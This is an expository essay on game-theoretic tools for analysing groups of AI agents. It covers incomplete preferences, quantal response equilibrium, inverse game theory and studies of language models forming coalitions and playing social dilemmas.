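Bargaining solutions, which pick one agreement from many, usually require more than each player's ranking of the possible agreements. Nash's solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains in utility over having no agreement. Suppose two people can divide $100 if they agree and get nothing otherwise. One person's utility equals the number of dollars they get, and the other, who is more cautious, has utility equal to the square root of theirs. If the cautious person gets x dollars, the product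 is √x × (100 − x), which is highest when x is about 33. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the solution depends on the shape of each utility function but not on its scale. If we knew only that the cautious person's utility was x raised to some power between 1/2 and 1, the solution could give them anything from about $33 to $50.

### Sorting failures by what the agents want

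*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses these concepts to classify the ways groups of AI agents can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. Conflict occurs when agents' objectives differ but overlap, and they end up off the Pareto frontier. By this definition, Rosa and Tom are in conflict even if they never argue. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

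Two agents have the same objective if they rank the outcomes identically, as members of a team that wins or loses together do. Agents competing for the same prize have different objectives, because each prefers the outcome in which it wins. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, training one on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules. Both models were trying to clear the road, but one moved right and the other moved left, and they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. As an example of conflict, the report cites tests in which 15 language models managed shared resources, including a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

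This classification is useful because the remedies differ. Agents with the same objective can solve most of their problems by communicating, since none of them has a reason to lie. But to apply the classification, we have to know whether the agents' objectives are the same, overlapping or opposed, and whether some other outcome would have been better for everyone. Preferential gaps can leave both questions without a definite answer.

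### Players who rank only some outcomes

Suppose two bakeries each choose whether to sell cakes or bread. Two sisters run the first bakery and care about both profit and the number of people they serve. Whatever the other bakery does, cakes give them 2 units of profit and 0 of service, written (2, 0), and bread gives them (0, 2). They have never settled how much profit they would give up to serve more people. The other bakery gets a payoff of 1 if it sells something different from the sisters and 0 if it sells the same thing.

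With incomplete preferences, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can get an outcome they prefer by switching strategy. The sisters never prefer bread to cakes or cakes to bread, so they never have a preferred alternative to switch to. If nobody randomises, the game has two equilibria. In one, the sisters sell cakes and the rival sells bread, and in the other, the sisters sell bread and the rival sells cakes. If the sisters may also randomise, they have no preferred alternative to any probability of selling cakes. Game theory then predicts a set of outcomes, and nothing in the sisters' preferences makes one more likely than another.

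Lloyd Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, showed how to find such sets when payoffs are made up of things like ships, men and money, whose relative values nobody can establish. He proved that the equilibria of such a game are exactly those of ordinary games in which each player maximises a weighted sum of the quantities. To find all of them, we have to try every combination of weights. In the bakery game, the sisters sell cakes if profit has more than half of the weight and bread if it has less. Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, point out that players can also use this kind of calculation to find out which comparisons they need to make. The sisters only need to decide whether profit or service matters more, not set an exact rate of exchange between them.

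Shapley studied mainly games in which one player wants to increase every quantity and the other wants to reduce every quantity. Even then, the two players may need different weights for those quantities. Suppose two navies compete for ships and money, and whatever one gains the other loses. If the first values a unit of money as much as two ships, and the second values a ship as much as two units of money, both gain when the first gives the second a ship for a unit of money. If both used the same weights, no deal could help both. Whether their objectives are fully or only partly opposed therefore depends on how each navy weighs ships against money, which neither may have decided.

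Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, extended Shapley's result to a much wider class of games. A combination of strategies is an equilibrium of a game with incomplete preferences exactly when it is an equilibrium under some completion of the players' preferences. Andrikopoulos gives a short proof. A completion keeps every strict preference a player already has, so if no player can gain by switching in the completed game, no player prefers a switch in the original one. Conversely, at an equilibrium of the original game, no player strictly prefers any outcome they could reach by switching, so we can complete each player's ranking with the current outcome at the top of those outcomes. The same strategies are then an equilibrium of the completed game.

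Weights can't always produce these completions. Suppose the sisters can also sell pies, which give them (0.9, 0.9). Neither cakes nor bread is better than pies on both counts, so selling pies can be part of an equilibrium. But no weights favour pies, because pies always score 0.9, while the product that provides the quantity with at least half the weight scores at least 1. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) describes this problem and shows how to find the missing equilibria with functions that compare the options only with the proposed equilibrium.

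They also point out that allowing mixed strategies can remove an equilibrium. Tossing a coin between cakes and bread gives the sisters (1, 1) on average, which is better than pies on both counts. If their preferences satisfy the conditions of the multi-utility theorem, they must prefer the coin toss, so pies are no longer defensible. In *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015) think it unreasonable to assume anything about how lotteries are ranked by players who can't rank all the outcomes.

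Kokkala and colleagues make a more basic objection to using equilibrium here, that players may have no clear reason to play their part in one. If the sisters sell cakes and the rival sells bread, the sisters have no reason to switch but no clear reason to stay either, so the rival can't rely on them to keep selling cakes. Kokkala and colleagues instead let each player consider a set of strategies that the others might use. A player discards a strategy only if another one gives a better outcome whatever the others do within that set, and the process repeats with the remaining strategies. In the two-product version of the bakery game, nobody can discard anything, so the two bakeries may end up selling the same thing. If the sisters decide that profit matters more, they discard bread and the rival then discards cakes, so the only predicted outcome is that the sisters sell cakes and the rival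 sells bread. Kokkala and colleagues prove that extra preferences of this kind never add strategies to the prediction.

According to *A Core Existence Theorem for Games Without Ordered Preferences*, economists had already proved that equilibria exist under suitable conditions even if preferences are neither complete nor transitive. But both methods usually give too many equilibria. As *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* observes, players who rank fewer outcomes find fewer switches that they prefer, so more combinations of strategies count as equilibria. The usual ways of choosing between equilibria also seem less promising in such games. One alternative, developed in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017), is to look for strategies with good worst-case guarantees. Another is to model what happens inside the player.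 Roemer (2005), in *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations*, relates Shapley's equilibrium to one in which each player is an organisation whose factions bargain with one another. If the sisters always settle their disagreements in the same way, an observer who knows how they do it can predict their behaviour more precisely than their shared preferences allow.

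Robots and software agents usually take many steps and often have several goals, which they can achieve in different combinations. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences*, study two players who take turns moving through a network of states. A player might want to visit both the kitchen and the living room, but have incomplete preferences over which goals to achieve if it can't achieve them all. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists when the result of every move is certain.

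The equilibrium depends on how the players' preferences are related. If the preferences are identical, no reachable outcome is better than the one the players reach. If they are opposed, each player secures a result that it can guarantee against any opponent, and it can't guarantee anything it prefers to that result. If they partly overlap, the equilibria also depend on whether a player needs the other's help to get something better, and whether the other is willing to give it.

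### When does an outcome count as conflict?

Preferential gaps also enlarge the Pareto frontier. For one outcome to dominate another, every player must rank it at least as high, and at least one must rank it higher. Suppose Tom cares about his independence as well as his income. His income is the payoff in the first table, and his independence is 1 if he fishes heavily and 0 if he fishes lightly. He gets (3, 0) if he and Rosa both fish lightly, and (1, 1) if they both fish heavily, so he no longer ranks the first outcome above the second. All four outcomes are now on the frontier, so nothing Rosa and Tom do counts as conflict, even if they empty the lake. If even one player in a game ranked no two outcomes, no outcome could dominate another.

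An analyst could restore the original verdict by choosing weights for Tom. If income has a weight of w and independence has the rest, fishing lightly together gives him 3w and fishing heavily together gives him 1. Fishing heavily together is a conflict if w is more than a third, but the analyst, not Tom, supplies the value of w.

The analyst might instead relax the definition and count a change as an improvement if someone gains and nobody ranks the new outcome below the old one. Going from heavy to light fishing passes this test, since Rosa gains and Tom has no preference. But a series of such improvements can make a player worse off, as in the money pump. Suppose the job-seeker moves from better-paid accounting to skydiving and then to ordinary accounting, and a business partner gains a little each time. Both moves pass the test, but the job-seeker ends up with a worse job than at the start.

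It seems better to keep the strict definition of conflict and accept that it sometimes doesn't settle whether an outcome is a conflict. The claim that nobody can show an outcome to be a conflict is much weaker when the players' preferences have many gaps than when they have none. A low rate of conflict among agents with very incomplete preferences would therefore be poor evidence that they cooperate well.

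### Players who choose partly at random

Even a small amount of noise can change a game, because each player has to allow for the others' mistakes, and this changes which of the player's own mistakes are costly. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this into the definition of equilibrium. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, player i picks strategy a with probability

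P(i picks a) = exp(U(a)/s) / Σ exp(U(b)/s),

where the sum runs over all of player i's strategies b, s is the noise scale, and U(a) is player i's expected utility from a when the other players choose with their own equilibrium probabilities. This is logit choice with one further requirement, that everyone's probabilities are consistent with everyone else's.

In matching pennies, let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads and q the probability that the hider does. Heads gives the matcher 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 more than tails, and it gives the hider (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p more. The equilibrium must satisfy

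p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4q − 1)/s)) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2p)/s)).

| Noise scale s | Matcher shows heads | Hider shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 26% |
| 1 | 66% | 42% |
| 10 | 52% | 50% |

With almost no noise, the players are close to the Nash equilibrium, as McKelvey and Palfrey proved for logit noise in general. With a lot of noise, both players choose each side about half the time. In between, the matcher favours heads, which has the bigger prize. This can't happen in the Nash equilibrium, because a hider who never made mistakes would take advantage of it. But people do favour the bigger prize in experiments with games of this kind. *Doing statistical game theory* notes that McKelvey and Palfrey took one of their examples from such an experiment by Jack Ochs.

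Quantal response equilibrium fits many experiments well, but Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that it can fit any behaviour in any game unless the noise is limited strongly enough. Suppose the hider shows heads 90% of the time and the matcher shows heads only 10% of the time. The matcher seems to be choosing badly, since heads would earn 2.7 on average and tails only 0.1. But suppose a random disturbance adds 3 to the matcher's utility for tails 90% of the time and subtracts 27 the rest of the time. The disturbance averages zero, like ordinary noise, but when it is positive it outweighs the 2.6 advantage of heads, so the matcher shows tails 90% of the time. The hider's behaviour fits ordinary logit noise with a scale of about 0.36. The two players are therefore in a quantal response equilibrium, and we would learn nothing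 from finding that the model fits.

The objection doesn't apply to the logit version, which has only one free number. A weaker restriction also makes the theory testable. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* describes "regular" equilibria, which must satisfy four conditions on random choice, including that players pick strategies with higher expected utility more often. In our game, this condition alone excludes all but an eighth of the possible combinations of the two players' probabilities of showing heads, and it rules out the strange behaviour above. If the matcher showed heads less than half the time, the hider would do better with heads and would show it more than half the time. But heads would then be better for the matcher too, who would have to show it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. So the matcher must show heads at least half the time, which requires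 the hider to show heads between 25% and 50% of the time. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* narrows the predictions further by requiring the noise to treat players and actions alike in various ways.

### How precisely do language models choose partners?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, estimated the noise in language models' choices when they form groups. They used six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and gave each agent scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The agents repeatedly decided whether to stay in their group or join another to answer a question. A group's value was its members' best score on each skill, averaged over the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members shared this value equally.

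For each language model, the researchers looked for the difference in value per member below which its choices became close to random. They found thresholds of about 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3, and used these as the noise scales of a logit model. Under the logit model, if one group is worth 0.3 more per member than another, a GPT-4 agent picks it 88% of the time and a Llama 3 agent 80% of the time.

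These figures are less informative than they look because Guo and colleagues did not fit the logit model to the choices. They defined the threshold as the difference at which a model starts to pick the worse group less than half the time. An agent with logit noise does this at every difference, however small, so its threshold would be zero. A model that picks the worse group at least half the time must be systematically misjudging the groups' values, which differs from choosing with noise.

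The formula's values also don't match the agents' choices. According to the formula, every agent gets at least 0.51 by working alone and at most 0.20 in any group, so all six should have stayed alone, but the groups had about two members on average. The researchers counted an arrangement as stable if the models chose not to move when asked. When the researchers prompted the models to compare the groups' skills and costs step by step, the share of stable arrangements rose from 42% to 73%, and the models' consistency when asked the same question again rose from 0.64 to 0.86. This is reasonable evidence that consistent agents reach stable arrangements more often, but not that those arrangements are best for them. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose quite differently.

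### Payoffs known only approximately

Suppose the players have exact utility functions, but an analyst has only estimates of them. Let u be a player's true utility and v the estimate, and suppose the two differ by at most ε for every combination of strategies. The expected utilities then also differ by at most ε, because the average of errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε.

The analyst finds a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, in which this player uses strategy a. Let b be any other strategy. With the other players' strategies held fixed,

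u(b) ≤ v(b) + ε ≤ v(a) + ε ≤ u(a) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because a is a best response in the estimated game. So no player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. We call such a combination of strategies a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game.

This is reassuring if the analyst can tell the players what to do, since nobody would lose much by complying, but much less so if the analyst wants to predict what they will do. Suppose Fay and Ed each choose between the coast road and the hill road. Ed gets 10 if he takes the same road as Fay and 0 otherwise. Fay's true utilities are 5.00 for the coast and 5.01 for the hills, wherever Ed goes. The analyst estimates them as 5.01 and 5.00, so the error ε is only 0.01. In the only equilibrium of the estimated game, both take the coast road, but in the true game both take the hill road.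 If Ed trusts the analyst, he takes the coast road while Fay takes the hill road, and he loses 10, a thousand times the error.

The theorem still holds in this example, because Fay would lose only 0.01 by taking the coast road. It limits how much a player could gain by switching from the predicted strategy, but not how much the others could lose if that player switches. Relying on the predictions is riskiest when one player is nearly indifferent and another has a lot at stake in that player's choice.

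Swapping u and v in the proof shows that every equilibrium of the true game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated one. An analyst who doesn't want to miss a true equilibrium can therefore list all the 2ε-equilibria of the estimated game. For Fay and Ed, this list includes both the coast and the hills, so uncertainty about utilities also makes the prediction a set of outcomes.

*Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (2021) deals with similar uncertainty, in which each unknown payoff belongs to a given set of numbers. Choosing one number from each set produces a completion of the game. An action is a possible equilibrium action if players use it in equilibrium in at least one completion, and a necessary equilibrium action if they do so in every completion. Both of Fay's roads are possible equilibrium actions, but neither is necessary.

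The calculation resembles Bade's. However, better measurement could narrow the prediction for Fay to a single road, while no measurement would remove the sisters' preferential gap.

### Players unsure of each other's utilities

The players may also be uncertain about each other's utilities. In 1967 John Harsanyi showed how to treat this as an ordinary game. Each player has a type, which determines their utility function and their beliefs about the others. Players know their own types but not each other's, and they all start from the same probabilities for the possible combinations of types. A strategy specifies what a player would do as each type. In equilibrium, every type of every player maximises its expected utility, given the other players' strategies and its beliefs about their types.

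Suppose the sisters in the bakery have now agreed on whether profit or service matters more, but their rival doesn't know what they decided. Harsanyi would give the sisters two types: one puts profit first and sells cakes, and the other puts service first and sells bread. A rival who sees a 60% chance that they put profit first expects to earn 0.6 from bread and 0.4 from cakes, and so sells bread. This gives a definite prediction for the rival and a 60% chance that the sisters sell cakes, whereas the original game produced only a list of equilibria.

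Quantal response equilibrium fits into the same framework if we treat the random disturbance to each player's utilities as that player's type, which the player knows and the others don't. Each type then makes a definite choice, which need not be a mistake. Each probability in the table for matching pennies is the chance that a player's type is one that chooses heads.

Harsanyi's method depends on having the right probabilities, and the standard version requires players to share the same starting probabilities. They don't share them if the rival thinks the sisters probably put profit first while the sisters think the rival expects the opposite. The method also needs each type to have a complete utility function. Kokkala and colleagues argue that players should use Harsanyi's method if they can assign probabilities to each other's complete preferences. They say their own method is for cases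 where the preferences themselves are incomplete. If the sisters haven't settled whether profit matters more, a rival who gives that a 60% probability is assigning a probability to a fact that doesn't yet exist. The rival could still estimate how often the sisters sell cakes, but only by watching what they do.

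## Can the goals of interacting agents be inferred from how they play?

The rival bakery can count how often the sisters sell cakes, but it can't infer their goals from that count. This is partly because the sisters haven't settled on their goals, but the problem remains when every player has a complete utility function. A player's actions depend on its utilities, on what it expects the others to do and, if the game has several equilibria, on which one the players are in. For example, British drivers keep left and French drivers keep right, but we can't conclude that they prefer different sides of the road.

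### Why did Rosa fish lightly?

The fishing game from the previous section is a prisoner's dilemma. Rosa and Tom both do better if they both fish lightly than if they both fish heavily, but each gains 1 by fishing heavily, whatever the other does. Suppose an observer sees Rosa fish lightly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts mention three possible reasons for cooperating.

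Rosa may care about Tom. Fishing lightly lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3, whatever he does. If her utility is her own payoff plus w times his, she fishes lightly whenever w is more than a third.

Alternatively, she may care only about herself but expect Tom to copy her next season. In that case, fishing lightly lowers her payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 next season, so she does it if she values a payoff next season at more than a third of the same payoff today.

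Rosa may also fish lightly because she thinks Tom will copy her, when in fact he always fishes heavily. An observer who assumes that she knows Tom's habits will conclude that she cares about him. If Rosa instead looks only one season ahead, she may fish heavily even though a longer view would favour restraint, and the observer may wrongly attribute this to selfishness.

Watching for longer can help an observer work out why Rosa fishes lightly. In a season that she knows to be the last, she has no reason to do so unless she cares about Tom. If she wrongly expected him to follow her example, she should change her behaviour once she has seen him ignore it. But the observer has to see those seasons and know what Rosa knew at the time.

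### Turning play into inequalities

Inverse game theory is the study of which utilities could have led players to play as they did. Kevin Waugh, Brian Ziebart and Andrew Bagnell studied a version of this problem in 2011, and Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers introduced the term in 2015. Both groups worked with correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light can coordinate the players.

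The observer assumes that the players are in equilibrium, so each player's expected utility from the observed strategy must be at least as high as from any alternative. Each alternative gives an inequality that is linear in the unknown payoffs, and the payoffs that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with flat sides. Kuleshov and Schrijvers gave fast methods for finding a point in this region when the observer knows that the game has a suitably simple structure, and they proved that the problem is computationally hard in general.

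The game of matching pennies from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. The matcher shows heads half the time and the hider shows heads a quarter of the time. Suppose an observer knows these frequencies but not the payoffs, and calls the matcher's payoffs a, b, c and d.

| | Hider shows heads | Hider shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | a | b |
| Matcher shows tails | c | d |

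The matcher uses both sides of the coin, so neither can be better than the other. This requires a/4 + 3b/4 = c/4 + 3d/4, which simplifies to

a − c = 3 × (d − b).

The matcher's gain from matching heads is three times the gain from matching tails. The true gains are 3 and 1, but 30 and 10 also fit, as do 0 and 0. Gains of −3 and −1 fit too, although they would mean that the matcher wants the coins to differ.

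By the same reasoning, the hider must gain equally from matching heads and from matching tails. The true gains are −1 and −1, but 1 and 1 fit equally well. So the players may have opposed interests, or they may both want to match and keep failing to coordinate, a problem they could solve by talking. Two players who wanted to match would probably have settled on one side of the coin by now, but that is a further assumption about which equilibria players reach and doesn't follow from the inequalities.

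The observer learns even less from players who don't randomise. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of two hunters who each hunt either stag or hare. Each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise, so the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. An observer who sees both hunt stag can infer only that each does at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag. The payoffs when the other hunts hare could be anything. Under some of the payoffs that fit, hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium, and under others there is a new equilibrium in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

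For a single agent, all the best ways of behaving are worth the same, but these hunters get 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other. So an observer who uses the wrong payoffs to predict what they will do elsewhere may also misjudge how well they will do. Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only payoffs that support every equilibrium of the true game. This would narrow the set, but an observer rarely sees all the equilibria, and even computing one can be impractical in a large game.

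### Assuming a formula for the payoffs

Payoffs of zero fit any play, just as a reward of zero fits anything a single agent does. Researchers therefore often assume that payoffs follow a formula with a few unknown numbers, as *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper's method for finding these numbers predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a widely used statistical forecasting method, but other payoffs might have predicted the prices equally well.

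A formula helps most when the observer sees several versions of the game. Suppose two bakeries compete on price. The first has no costs and wants to maximise its revenue. It sells A − B × p + q loaves, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. Its revenue is p × (A − B × p + q), which is highest when A − 2B × p + q = 0. In one month the rival charges $2 and the first bakery charges $3, so A − 6B + 2 = 0. In another month both charge $4, so A − 8B + 4 = 0. Only A = 4 and B = 1 satisfy both equations, but infinitely many pairs would fit either month alone.

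*Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (Maddux, Pagan and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to players who make mistakes. The method finds every set of values for the unknown numbers in the payoffs that makes the largest mistake in the record as small as possible. The players can still be adjusting rather than in equilibrium, as long as each new move is roughly an improvement on the player's last one, given what the others did last time. The payoffs must be linear in the unknown numbers.

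The inference depends heavily on the formula, which can be wrong. If the bakery in the example also cared about how many people it served, the observer would still find values for A and B that fit both months perfectly, but those values would misdescribe its customers.

### How much play does an observer need?

An observer can estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed play and decide later how to choose among them, instead of assuming a formula at the start. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) worked out how much data this takes for two players with n actions each. They assume that all payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and that the observer sees independent draws from a fixed equilibrium. The estimate is accurate to within ε if every payoff table in the true set differs by at most ε in each entry from some table in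 the estimated set, and vice versa.

If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed amount of data is always enough to infer their goals. Suppose Tom always fishes heavily. If Rosa always does so too, heavy fishing must be at least as good for her as light fishing. But if she fishes lightly in one season out of a million, the two must be exactly equally good for her, because otherwise she would never fish lightly. Payoffs of 1 for heavy fishing and −1 for light fishing are therefore possible if she never fishes lightly, but far from any possible payoffs if she occasionally does. An observer might have to watch for a million seasons to find out which is the case, and even longer if she fished lightly more rarely.

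One way round this is to assume that players never use an action with a probability between zero and some minimum π. The number of observations needed is then of the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the chance of failure that the observer accepts. The part before the plus sign comes from having to see every action that the players use. For example, an action that a player uses 5% of the time has a 1% chance of remaining unseen after 90 rounds. The rest comes from estimating the frequencies, and halving ε makes it four times as large.

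The observer can also assume that the players are only approximately in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain more than α by switching. Very rare actions then matter less, because a player can occasionally take a bad action without losing more than α on average. When ε is small, the number of observations needed is on the order of (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε² × α), so it doubles each time α halves. The observer also has to know α.

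In both cases, the observer need only record how often each player takes each action, then return every payoff table for which those frequencies would be an exact or approximate equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. But these results concern how quickly an observer can find the set, and more data doesn't make the true set smaller. In matching pennies, even an observer with unlimited data could not rule out payoffs of zero or payoffs with the wrong sign.

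### Learning from mistakes

An agent's mistakes can reveal utilities that could not be inferred from perfect play. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as when a shop sets prices or a security force plans its patrols. The table shows one of their examples, with the leader's payoff first.

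| | Follower picks X | Follower picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader picks 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A follower who makes no mistakes always picks Y. The leader's best choice is then 2, which earns 1.1 instead of 0.9, but the leader never learns how slightly the follower prefers Y to X. If the follower instead has logit noise with a scale of 0.13, which is typical of estimates from experiments with people, the follower picks X about 32% of the time. The leader can work out from that frequency that Y is better for the follower by about 0.13 × log(68/32) ≈ 0.1. The leader can also see that 2 now loses about 31 on average, while 1 earns more than 30.

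If the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact response probabilities, m well-chosen mixed strategies are enough to recover the follower's utilities, however many actions the follower has. This leaves undetermined only a constant for each of the leader's actions, which doesn't affect the follower's choices. If the leader sees only individual responses, it needs more observations, but the number still grows moderately with the size of the game. A perfectly rational follower reveals only its best response each time, and earlier methods for learning from such followers could need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

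The result assumes that the leader can try out different strategies and that the follower has logit noise on a known scale. Not knowing the scale would do little harm, because the ratio of utility to noise is enough to predict this follower. It would be more serious to assume logit noise when the follower in fact picks X 32% of the time out of habit, because the difference of 0.1 would then be meaningless.

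Freihaut and Ramponi find that noise also helps with the hunters. Suppose one hunter has a noise scale of 2 and the other has a scale of 1. With the true payoffs, they hunt stag about 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and let y be the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. Applying the logit formula in reverse gives

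0.89x − 0.11y = 2 × log(0.78/0.22) ≈ 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = log(0.89/0.11) ≈ 2.09.

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, the true values. This rules out the misleading payoffs that fitted when the observer saw only two people hunting stag.

However, the observer had to know both noise scales and that the hunters had the same payoffs. The noise scales also had to differ. If they were equal, the hunters would hunt stag equally often, and the two equations would be the same. If the hunters' payoffs could differ, each hunter would provide only one equation for two unknowns.

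The problem is worse in larger games. A player with 10 actions who faces an opponent with 10 actions has 100 payoffs, but the player's choice frequencies provide only nine equations. In general, an observer can learn from noisy play how good each action is on average against what the others actually do. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an observer can recover more if one player's gain is always the other's loss and each payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each player's action. In a single-round game, though, the second assumption means that neither player's best action depends on what the other does, so little of the strategic problem is left.

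They also study games with many steps, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The data their method needs for these games grows with the number of combinations of actions. Five agents with 10 actions each have 100,000 combinations in every state, and the observer needs a simulator that can show what follows from any of them.

### Paying players to find out what they want

An observer who can change the game can also infer Rosa's utility difference by gradually raising a bonus for fishing lightly until she switches. Rosa gets 1 more from fishing heavily than from fishing lightly, so she would switch once the bonus was slightly more than 1. This works if Rosa responds to the current bonus, but an agent that learns from experience also responds to past rewards and may keep fishing heavily long after the bonus has passed 1.

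*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that handles this. It works for any learner with no regret in the long run, in the sense explained earlier for the film viewer. In each round, the person running the experiment, called the principal, lowers the payment for whatever the agent has just chosen and raises the other payments to keep the total the same. Suppose an agent values coffee at 0.8 and tea at 0.2, and both payments start at 1. The agent mostly chooses coffee, so the payment for coffee falls and the payment for tea rises. Over time the average payments approach 0.7 for coffee and 1.3 for tea, so that each drink is worth 1.5 to the agent with its payment included. The difference between the payments, 0.6, equals the difference between the agent's utilities for the two drinks.

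With several agents, the principal studies one at a time, offering the others a large bonus for following its recommendations, and repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. The agents also need private signals so that what they learn in one phase doesn't carry over into the next. The number of rounds grows as a power of the number of combinations, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it must grow at least roughly in proportion to that number. An agent could mislead the principal only by accepting a lasting loss, which the no-regret assumption rules out.

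This method avoids the difficulty with the hunters, because the principal can produce combinations that the players would never reach on their own. But it reveals only how agents compare their own actions. Suppose we subtract 3 from Rosa's payoffs whenever Tom fishes lightly. She then gets 1 for fishing heavily and 0 for fishing lightly, whatever Tom does. She would respond to every payment as before, but she would no longer care how Tom fishes. If we change Tom's payoffs in the same way, fishing heavily together becomes the best outcome for both of them.

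The principal therefore can't tell whether Rosa and Tom are in a prisoner's dilemma or already have everything they want. As Zhang and colleagues note, the difference doesn't matter for predicting what they will do, because the equilibria are the same. The principal can even use the estimates to steer agents towards outcomes it prefers. But it needs to know the difference to decide whether Rosa and Tom would benefit from a fishing quota. To find out, someone would have to offer Rosa a choice that affects what Tom does, for example by asking how much she would pay for a limit on his catch.

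### Language models in three social dilemmas

Abels and colleagues tried to separate what language models value from how they decide. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

In the public goods game, this number was a contribution. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players could lose part of what they had kept if their joint contribution was too low. In the common-pool dilemma, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The choices also affected the environment, and the prompt reported these effects separately from the tokens.

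Apart from a fixed scale, the researchers assumed that a model's utility was

m × [(1 − a) × own tokens + a × partner's tokens] − q × (gap between the two) + e × environmental benefit,

with m, e and the absolute value of q adding up to 1. A model with a = 0 cares only about its own tokens, and one with a = 1 cares only about its partner's. A positive q means that it dislikes inequality, and a negative q means that it likes it.

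Five more numbers described how the model turned this utility into choices, namely how much it discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one round ahead, how much logit noise it had, how strongly it tended to repeat its last choice, and how often it chose at random. A low contribution could result from little concern for the partner, from discounting or from looking only one round ahead. The researchers therefore estimated all the numbers together by Bayesian inference, using 500 scenarios for each game. Each model played 100 of these scenarios ten times, which helped measure its noise.

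They also gave the models 15 elicitation tests, 10 of them adapted from earlier research. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient, and in others it chose between tokens for itself and a benefit to the environment. The researchers fitted the same utility function to these answers.

The two sets of estimates were very different when the models had no instructions about what to value. In the elicitation tests, all three models weighted their own tokens and the other person's about equally. In the games, a was close to zero for every model. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games, and in the common-pool dilemma it was close to zero for all three.

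Short-sightedness alone can't explain this. In all three games, the models still earned more for themselves in the last round, with nothing left to plan for, than the utilities fitted to the elicitation tests predicted. Their partners often did well too, but this isn't evidence of altruism, because a selfish player in the collective-risk and common-pool dilemmas may have good reason to prevent a loss that would hit both players. It remains unclear why the models seemed more generous in the tests. Unlike the tests, the games involve several conflicting goals at once, but they also present the choices differently, and the experiment didn't vary these differences separately.

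In another part of the study, the models received one of 24 instructions, or personas, such as to care only about the environment or to care equally about themselves and others. Twenty-three of the personas specified weights that the researchers could compare with their estimates.

| Setting | Correlation between intended and estimated weights | Average weight on the environment for a persona that cares about nothing else |
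|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Common-pool dilemma | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| Elicitation tests | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The correlations are high partly because many of the personas are extreme. Finer differences often disappeared. For example, the average estimate of the weight on tokens in the games was 0.471 when the intended weight was a third and 0.484 when it was a half. The environmental persona also had much less effect in the common-pool dilemma than elsewhere, so a developer who had checked it only with elicitation tests would have greatly overestimated its effect there.

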